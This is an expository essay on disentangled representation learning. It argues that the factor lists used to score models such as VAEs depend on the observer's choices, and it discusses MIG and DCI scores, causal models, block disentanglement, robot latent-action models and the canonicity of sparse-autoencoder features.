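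Pairs that share a hue would close this gap, since consistency for every factor implies full disentanglement. But if someone collected pairs that share the value of hue minus column, the same theorem would guarantee that factor instead. Likewise, pairs matched on x and pairs matched on y lead to Cartesian coordinates, while pairs matched on distance and pairs matched on direction lead to polar ones. Each of these sets rules out all mixtures of its own factors and leaves only the freedom to relabel each factor's values, so the list of factors depends entirely on how someone chooses to match the pictures.

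Shu and colleagues require a method to work for every oracle in a broad class, so that success can't be due to a model's inductive bias. Because the method must work for all of them, it gives no grounds for preferring one oracle over another.

In their experiments on five datasets, models trained with pairs or rankings for every factor consistently got high MIG scores. They also trained 864 models on 3D Shapes with supervision for only one or a few factors, and found that consistency and restrictiveness mostly rose together, although the theory doesn't require this. They attribute this link to inductive bias, and think the link has led other researchers to believe that labels for a factor are enough to disentangle it.

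In *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) had already described a gap of this kind. They trained models on pairs of pictures that show the same car from different viewpoints. Such pairs are enough to identify the features that belong to the car, but they never show that two different cars are facing the same way. A model could therefore measure the viewpoint clockwise for half the cars and anticlockwise for the others, and still reproduce every pair perfectly. Szabó and colleagues called this the reference ambiguity and proved that it can occur whenever at least two viewpoints are equally likely.

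It does not always occur in practice. They rendered about 3,000 types of car from 24 viewpoints. On a white background, their models correctly transferred the viewpoint from one car to another in every case they examined. When they put random photographs behind the cars, some transfers were wrong, though most were still right. The pairs gave the same information about the cars in both cases, so the difference must come from how easily the model could relate one car's pictures to another's.

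There is a right way to match orientations across different cars, because a car has a front. It is less clear how to match them across the shapes in dSprites, such as an ellipse and an upright heart. The designers had to pick a zero angle for each shape, and other choices would have served equally well.

The designers' choice of zero orientation for each shape affects the scores, even though the list would contain shape, scale, orientation, x and y either way. Suppose one latent copies the orientation but uses a different zero for each of the three shapes. Its value alone narrows the listed orientation to three possibilities. If we ignore the shapes' symmetries, the latent contains log₂ 40 − log₂ 3 = 3.74 of the 5.32 bits of information in the listed orientation, and the MIG entry for orientation is 0.70. If the designers had used the latent's zeros, the entry would have been 1.

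### Changing one thing alone

Defining factors by intervention still requires someone to choose the list. On this proposal, a factor is something that one can change while leaving everything else as it was, but the result depends on what counts as everything else. For example, an intervention might raise the x of the heart at (3, 4) to 4. If the other factor is y, then y stays at 4 and the heart moves to (4, 4). If the other factor is the distance from the centre, then the distance stays at 5 and the heart moves to (4, 3). Both interventions change x and leave every other listed factor alone, so one needs the whole list to say what it means to change x alone.

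This holds in the standard theory of interventions. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl describe a situation by a set of variables and a set of equations, each equation representing a distinct mechanism that an outside action could alter without altering the others. In their account, a claim that one event caused another is true or false only relative to such a model, and the person who builds the model chooses the variables.

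In one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the model has one variable for each throw and one for the shattering, both throws count as causes. If it also has variables for whether each rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. Halpern and Pearl call this dependence on the model "a feature of our model, not a bug", since people can then argue about which model better represents the situation, though they add that the answer may not be obvious.

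In this example the larger model is fairly clearly better, because it records which rock hit the bottle and the smaller one leaves that out. A causal claim can therefore depend on a choice of variables even when one choice is better than another. But these two models differ in how much information they contain. Choosing is harder when the lists contain the same information in different coordinates.

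The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to raise this kind of difficulty. If we take 2050 as the date in his definition, a thing is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds first examined after 2050 to be green. The date in its definition makes "grue" look artificial to us, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" artificial for the same reason, because they would have to define it as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise.

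Hue and hue minus column are related in the same way, since each can be defined from the other using the column. Goodman's answer was that people have long used "green" successfully in predictions and have not used "grue". If that is the only difference, the choice depends on how people have used the words in the past.

### Laws that survive a fault

Another reply is that some variables support simpler or more stable laws. Suppose switch A controls lamp 1 and switch B controls lamp 2. The obvious list for the switches is A and B, but someone could instead list A and D, where D is whether the switches differ. They could also describe the lamps by lamp 1 and whether the lamps differ. While the switches and lamps all work, each description has two laws, and they are equally simple. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to prefer either description, as long as one may redescribe the effects along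 with the causes.

They come apart when something breaks:

| Event | Laws with A and B | Laws with A and D |
|---|---|---|
| everything works | lamp 1 follows A; lamp 2 follows B | lamp 1 follows A; the lamps differ when D is true |
| bulb 1 burns out | lamp 1 is off; lamp 2 follows B | lamp 1 is off; the lamps differ when exactly one of "A is on" and D is true |
| bulb 2 burns out | lamp 1 follows A; lamp 2 is off | lamp 1 follows A; the lamps differ when A is on |

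Each fault changes one law in the list with A and B, but the loss of bulb 1 changes both laws in the list with A and D. A defender of D could imagine an event that puts out lamp 1 for good and also makes lamp 2 light up only when the switches differ. That event would change one law in the list with A and D and two in the list with A and B. It is logically possible, but bulbs don't burn out that way. Which faults happen on their own is a matter of fact that users of either list could discover by watching the lamps.

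This gives a reason to prefer one list in some cases where groups of actions did not settle the choice. The robot with the painted arm can run out of paint and still push, which suggests that pushing and painting are separate mechanisms. Column and hue would then be a better list than column and hue minus column, which the robot might otherwise use. The bead on the motor-driven rod gives a similar reason to prefer x and y. If one motor fails, only one law changes in those coordinates, but both laws change in coordinates along the diagonals.

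Simon and colleagues offer a substitute for interventions when only pictures are available. They require every combination of factor values to be possible, which treats each factor as something one could change without changing the others. On a square canvas, this rules out a list of x and x + y, since x + y reaches its maximum only when x does. But if columns and hues wrap around, every column can occur with every hue and also with every value of the hue minus the column, so the condition accepts both lists and can't replace the observation that the paint ran out.

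Laws of motion can also favour particular coordinates regardless of who is watching, and different systems favour different ones. If we ignore air resistance, a thrown ball keeps a constant horizontal speed while its vertical speed changes at a steady rate, so each Cartesian coordinate has a law that doesn't involve the other. In polar coordinates around the thrower, each law involves both coordinates. For a planet, the Sun's pull along x also depends on y. Polar coordinates are simpler here because, once we know the planet's constant angular momentum, the law for its distance from the Sun doesn't involve its direction.

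Some systems, such as the bead in the round dish, have no preferred pair of perpendicular axes. The heart in dSprites gives even less basis for choosing axes, because it obeys no laws of motion. The dataset contains no sequence of events, no forces and no parts that could fail separately. The only mechanism is the drawing program, whose designers chose the settings.

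## Evaluating a representation when several factor lists are defensible

Researchers still need to compare models on datasets such as dSprites, where neither the images nor any law of motion determines which list of factors is right. The list can affect the comparison through the data, the score, and the choice of which trained model to keep.

### Where the list enters

If a dataset's designer combines every value of x with every value of y, the two factors are independent in the data. This gives any VAE that penalises dependence between its latent variables an advantage when it is scored against a list containing x and y, even though it receives no labels.

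Scores use the factor list in different ways. Carbonneau and colleagues describe scores that train predictors, such as DCI, scores that measure information, such as MIG, and scores based on interventions. To compute the intervention-based score introduced with the β-VAE, a researcher picks a factor, draws many pairs of pictures that share its value, and averages the absolute differences between their latents. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor was held fixed, and its accuracy is the score. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger, 2022) points out that this classifier can be right every time even if the representation fails to separate one of the factors, presumably because the classifier can identify that factor by elimination. MIG would usually be low for that factor.

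Two disentanglement scores can rank models differently even when they use the same list of factors. According to Carbonneau and colleagues, most scores correlate on simple datasets but not on more realistic ones, and even scores that correlate don't always rank the same model highest. They advise choosing a score to suit the application.

The factor list's effect is hardest to see when researchers train many models and keep the best. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended their earlier study to more than 14,000 models, covering six methods, eight datasets and seven scores. They found that the random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Without labels, they could not reliably identify the good models, even when they reused settings that had worked well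 on another dataset.

So the factor list can affect which representation a researcher ends up with, even if it wasn't used in training. If fifty runs produce different axes and the researcher keeps the run with the highest MIG, the choice of axes depends on the labels. Several groups have since ranked models without labels, with moderate success, but their methods also favor some representations over others.

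### Two models that swap places

Suppose some clips of a rolling ball, like those that Joseph and colleagues used, combine eight evenly spaced directions with seven speeds, from 1 to 7 metres per second, giving 56 equally common velocities. Model A's two latents copy the horizontal and vertical velocity exactly, while Model B's two latents copy the speed and direction exactly.

With horizontal and vertical velocity as the factors, each factor has an entropy of 4.36 bits. In model A, the matching latent carries all 4.36 bits, but the other latent also carries 2.90 bits about the same factor, because the two velocities are dependent in these clips. Each MIG entry is therefore (4.36 − 2.90)/4.36 = 0.33. In model B, the direction latent carries 2.25 bits about horizontal velocity and the speed latent carries 2.11, so its MIG entry is 0.03.

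If the factors are speed and direction, model B gets a perfect score. Model A gets 0 because its two latents are equally informative about speed and equally informative about direction.

The table also shows the average share of a factor's variance that a linear predictor can explain from both latents together, and the same share for a predictor that can learn any function. The direction is an angle from 0 to 315 degrees.

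| Measure | Listed factors | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | horizontal, vertical | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| MIG | speed, direction | 0 | 1 |
| linear recovery | horizontal, vertical | 1 | 0.26 |
| linear recovery | speed, direction | 0.26 | 1 |
| unrestricted recovery | either list | 1 | 1 |

Rotating the latents' axes doesn't affect linear recovery, as the DSReg results showed. But the models' ranking still reverses between the two lists, because speed and direction are not linear mixtures of the two velocities. The scores also depend on how the designer writes the values down. If the list gave direction as a cosine and a sine, a linear predictor could explain 80 per cent of its variance from model A's latents, instead of 52 per cent. The unrestricted predictor gives a tie on both lists, but only because its score doesn't reflect any of the differences between the models.

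Averaging the MIG scores over the two lists would not be neutral either. Model B would average 0.52 and model A 0.17, largely because the clips follow a grid of speeds and directions. If the clips had instead combined every horizontal velocity with every vertical velocity, model A would have scored 1 on its own list, and model B would have scored less than 1 on its own.

### Declaring a list, or using several

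The simplest remedy is to name the factor list and say what it is for. Readers can then check and dispute a specific claim, such as "This model separates x from y, which our two motors control", instead of being told only that "This model is disentangled". Declaring the list takes only a sentence, but it narrows the claim and doesn't help readers compare two papers that declare different lists.

It helps to report scores under several factor lists. If one model wins under every defensible list, the choice of list doesn't matter for that comparison. If the ranking changes, as it did for the rolling ball, which model is better depends on the purpose. The extra labels take almost no work for synthetic data, since a formula converts x and y into distance and direction, but for photographs someone may have to annotate everything again.

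Researchers still have to choose which lists to include from infinitely many candidates, and they can search for one that gives a high score after training. The gain can be large, as with the self-motion latent whose score more than doubled under polar coordinates. Committing to the lists before looking at any latents would remove most of the temptation to search for a better score.

### Scoring a group instead of its axes

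Where there is no good reason to prefer one pair of axes, it makes sense to score the group as a whole. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, give this idea a precise form. CRL stands for causal representation learning, which tries to recover variables that may influence one another. Elementwise disentanglement requires each latent to be an invertible function of one true variable. Block disentanglement requires only that a set of latents, taken together, be an invertible function of a set of variables of the same size:

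latents in the block = φ(variables in the block)

The function φ can mix the variables inside the block but cannot depend on any variable outside it. If the block is an object's position, latents equal to x and y pass, and so do latents equal to x + y and x − y.

The learner receives data from several environments. Each environment intervenes on an unknown set of variables, changing how they behave, and the block contains every variable that at least one environment changes. Acartürk and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the block under two main conditions. Every direct cause of a variable in the block must also be in the block, and the environments must differ enough for their combined effects to cover the whole block. This list of groups is based on what someone was able to change, not on a designer's labels, so an experimenter with different equipment could get different blocks.

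The researchers tested the idea on videos of a simulated robot arm with six joint angles, filmed by two cameras. The videos did not meet several of the theorem's conditions. For example, each environment mainly moved one joint, but the others moved a little too. The researchers gave the model no joint angles during training, but they specified how many latents the block should have and penalised any effect of the environments on latents outside it. Afterwards they trained a flexible predictor to recover the true angles from the block.

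With 32 latents in all, the block explained 61 per cent of the angles' variance, compared with 23 per cent without the penalty. All 32 latents explained 67 per cent with the penalty and 77 per cent without it. The penalty therefore concentrated information about the angles in the block, but reduced the amount in the latents as a whole.

If a block determines the joint angles exactly, it scores 1 however the angles are described, for instance as the sum and difference of two angles. Scores below 1 can change with the description, because a predictor may recover the sum better than the difference.

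Because of this tolerance, an engineer who wants one latent for the elbow can't tell from the score whether there is one. The score also doesn't penalise a block that contains extra information. This experiment tested that weakness only mildly, since the joint angles varied but the lighting and background stayed fixed. Someone also has to decide how large a block may be, because if a single block covers every factor, any representation that loses no information gets a perfect score.

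### A robot paper with a list and a use

If a representation has a purpose, researchers can test how well it serves that purpose. *GDLAM* does this and also scores its latents against a list of factors, so it shows how the two kinds of evidence compare. Its model summarises the change between two video frames in four groups of 32 latents. The aim is to use videos without recorded commands to prepare robots for their tasks.

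The paper calls its disentanglement scores "label-free", but only the training was label-free. The scores compare the latents with the paper's seven recorded factors for the robot's hand and gripper. The model scored 0.68 on MIG and 0.88 on DCI, while the best earlier model scored 0.37 and 0.60. On Modularity, which measures how far each group carries information about only one factor, the scores were 0.86 and 0.58.

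How to interpret the 0.86 depends on the number of factors in the list. With seven factors, a group that is equally informative about two of them has a Modularity of 0.83. Four groups can't give seven factors a group each. If three groups covered two factors each and the fourth covered one, the average would be 0.875, so a score of 0.86 is compatible with most groups combining two factors. The comparison with earlier models is also uneven because their codes have no groups. The paper treats each code as one large group, so the resulting Modularity is weak evidence of how the individual latents are arranged.

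The recorded actions also influenced the choice of model. *GDLAM* reports DCI scores of 0.48, 0.69, 0.88 and 0.85 for one, two, four and eight groups respectively, and uses four as the best balance.

The seven factors don't suit every robot in the paper. In its test on a real two-armed robot, the commands consist of sixteen numbers, covering seven joints and a gripper for each arm. A factor list based on those commands would have been quite different.

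Another test in the GDLAM paper needs no list of factors. It disturbs one group of latents, redraws the next frame, and measures how much each group's region of the image changes. The average relative change was 0.91 in the disturbed group's own region and 0.05 in the others. For the best earlier model, whose code was split in half for the comparison, the figures were 0.68 and 0.24. This is evidence that the groups can be changed separately, although GDLAM was trained for this and the earlier models were not. The test doesn't show what the groups represent, and the paper says there is no guarantee that they match human concepts.

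Task success can be measured without a list of factors, for example by checking whether a robot has put a stapler in the right compartment. In one set of simulated tasks, robots prepared with GDLAM succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time, against 57.3 per cent for the best alternative. In another set, the figures were 94.4 and 92.4 per cent. On the real robot, with a separate policy for each of eight tasks and 20 attempts at each, GDLAM succeeded in 85 of 160 attempts, the best alternative in 78, and a robot without this preparation in 69. The gap of seven successes between GDLAM and the best alternative could easily be luck, though GDLAM also did better in both sets of simulated tasks.

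Such tests take a lot of work and cover only the tasks tried. They also don't isolate the benefit of separate groups, because GDLAM's latents carry more information about the robot's actions than the other codes do. But a high disentanglement score can't replace these tests. Across thousands of models, Locatello and colleagues could not confirm that disentangled representations let later systems learn from fewer examples, one of the main benefits people had expected.

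### Agreement between models

Like Duan and colleagues, Holtz and colleagues rank models by how closely different training runs match, but they compare how the networks develop during training. They take a specification, such as a VAE with eight latents and a β of 4, and train it from several random starts. After each pass through the data, they record the activity inside the decoder for the same set of pictures and work out which pictures produce similar activity. A specification ranks highly if these similarities match across its networks throughout training.

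They tested the method on dSprites with five values of β and five numbers of latents, which gives 25 specifications. The rank correlation with MIG was 0.60 with five random starts per specification and 0.69 with 25. The correlation with the β-VAE's intervention score rose from 0.54 to 0.61. These are useful correlations for a method without labels, but using 25 starts for every specification means training 625 networks. The method also ranks specifications rather than individual runs, so it can't be used to choose among a specification's 25 networks, which matters because the random start has such a large effect.

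Holtz and colleagues base the method on Rolínek and colleagues' finding that VAEs tend to learn latents with perpendicular effects on the picture. If that tendency leads every run to the same axes, the runs will agree, whether or not a designer listed those axes. The tilted rectangle that Wu and Wang moved around a canvas is a likely example. VAEs whose latents all followed the rectangle's sides would agree with one another but score badly against x and y. Networks that all failed to encode orientation could also agree. A moderate correlation on dSprites therefore suggests that the models' shared bias and the designers' list mostly coincide there, but they may not on other data.

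The choice of factor list affects how one reads an experiment's results. Holtz and colleagues count four factors in dSprites, treating position as one, and note that agreement was best for networks with four latents, the "true" number. The dataset's designers varied five factors, counting x and y separately. The experiment tested networks with four and eight latents but none with five, so its results can't support one count over the other.

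### A vision-language model as the observer

Collections of photographs and home videos don't come with factors, so someone has to write a list and label the data. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, hand this work to a vision-language model, which can look at images and answer questions about them in words. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Show the model pairs of samples and ask it to describe the visible differences.
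2. Have a language model cluster these descriptions into factors, such as hair colour, and discard the ones that rarely come up.
3. Have the vision-language model collect the values it sees for each factor and merge them into a short set, such as black, brown and blonde.
4. Ask it to choose one of these values for every sample.

Researchers can then use the labels to compute DCI or similar scores. They can also swap a few latents between two videos, decode the result, and use the model to identify which factors changed.

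Barami and colleagues tried this on VoxCelebOne, a collection of videos of people talking, and compared the model's labels with those of human annotators on 100 samples.

| Factor | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| sex | 1.00 |
| background | 0.92 |
| hair colour | 0.84 |
| hair style | 0.81 |
| lighting | 0.72 |
| shirt colour | 0.63 |

They attribute the low figures for lighting and shirt colour to ambiguous images, which people also find difficult. In a second test, they used Sprites, a set of animated characters, and 3D Shapes, which both have lists of factors from their designers. They ranked disentanglement methods by the average of four scores, once with the designers' labels and once with the automatic procedure, and the two rankings were almost identical.

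The agreement figures show that, once the model has chosen a factor, it applies it much as people do. They don't test the choice, because the annotators labelled the factors that the model had proposed. The rankings are a better test of the whole procedure, but most of the factors in those two datasets have everyday names, such as hair colour, floor colour and shape. A model that puts differences into words will describe hair as black or brown, but it is unlikely to report hue and saturation, or the distance of a heart from the centre of the canvas.

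The vision-language model therefore replaces the designer as the observer. This may be better for some purposes, such as photo editing, because the model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so its list probably reflects what many people would notice better than one designer's list does. A physicist might need different factors. Users can add factors that the model missed, and the model will then find the values of those factors, so the list can partly reflect the users' own purposes. Newer models would probably label shirts more accurately, but the list would still depend on the model.

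Methods do not yet work well enough on such videos for ranking them to be very useful. When Barami and colleagues trained their best method on VoxCelebOne and swapped the latents for sex between two people, the images were blurred and the background was still mixed in with the other factors.

### The same question about language models

Language model researchers have a similar disagreement about features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a network's internal activity, a long vector of numbers, and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones).

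They illustrate the problem with objects in three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, and describe the same square with one. Training rewards descriptions that use few features, so it can favour the nine combined features. This resembles the choice between listing shape and scale as two factors and listing "kind" as one.

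To test completeness, they moved features between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same language model, either GPT-2 or Gemma 2. Of 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half as large, and adding such features to the smaller one tended to improve its reconstructions. To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE on the features of a first. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others. The decompositions are incomplete, since it captured only about 55 per cent of the variation in the original features.

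Leask and colleagues conclude that dictionary size is a subjective choice, which researchers should make to suit their task. They studied two language models and no very large SAEs, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a network's activity is a sum of a few features from some fixed dictionary. They prove that any other dictionary of the same size that describes the activity exactly must, for some inputs, use more features than the original ever does. A smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice the original's maximum, and even a larger one can't lower that maximum. Their proof requires every combination of features, up to the permitted number, to occur in many different proportions. The coloured shapes don't meet this condition, because no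 object is both red and blue, and a feature such as "square" is either present or absent. That is why the dictionary with nine features can use only one per object.

They also trained SAEs of increasing size on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and came back in the largest SAEs. This is good evidence that many features don't depend on the researcher's choice of size, although the other 30 per cent or so might.

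Some of the remaining disagreement between SAEs may come from choosing different axes for the same subspace. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, varying only their random starts. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Together, these unstable features still covered much the same subspace each time, as if every run had picked different axes within it. Comparing subspaces would therefore show more agreement between the runs than comparing individual features. The unstable features also had little effect on the language model's predictions.

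Whether a feature stands for one concept depends on how finely someone divides concepts. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) therefore define the one-concept requirement relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, much as a careful user of DCI would declare a list of factors. They add that nobody can write out the full set for real language models, so researchers have one language model describe each feature and a second one check whether the description predicts when the feature is active. This means the result also depends on which models describe and check the features.
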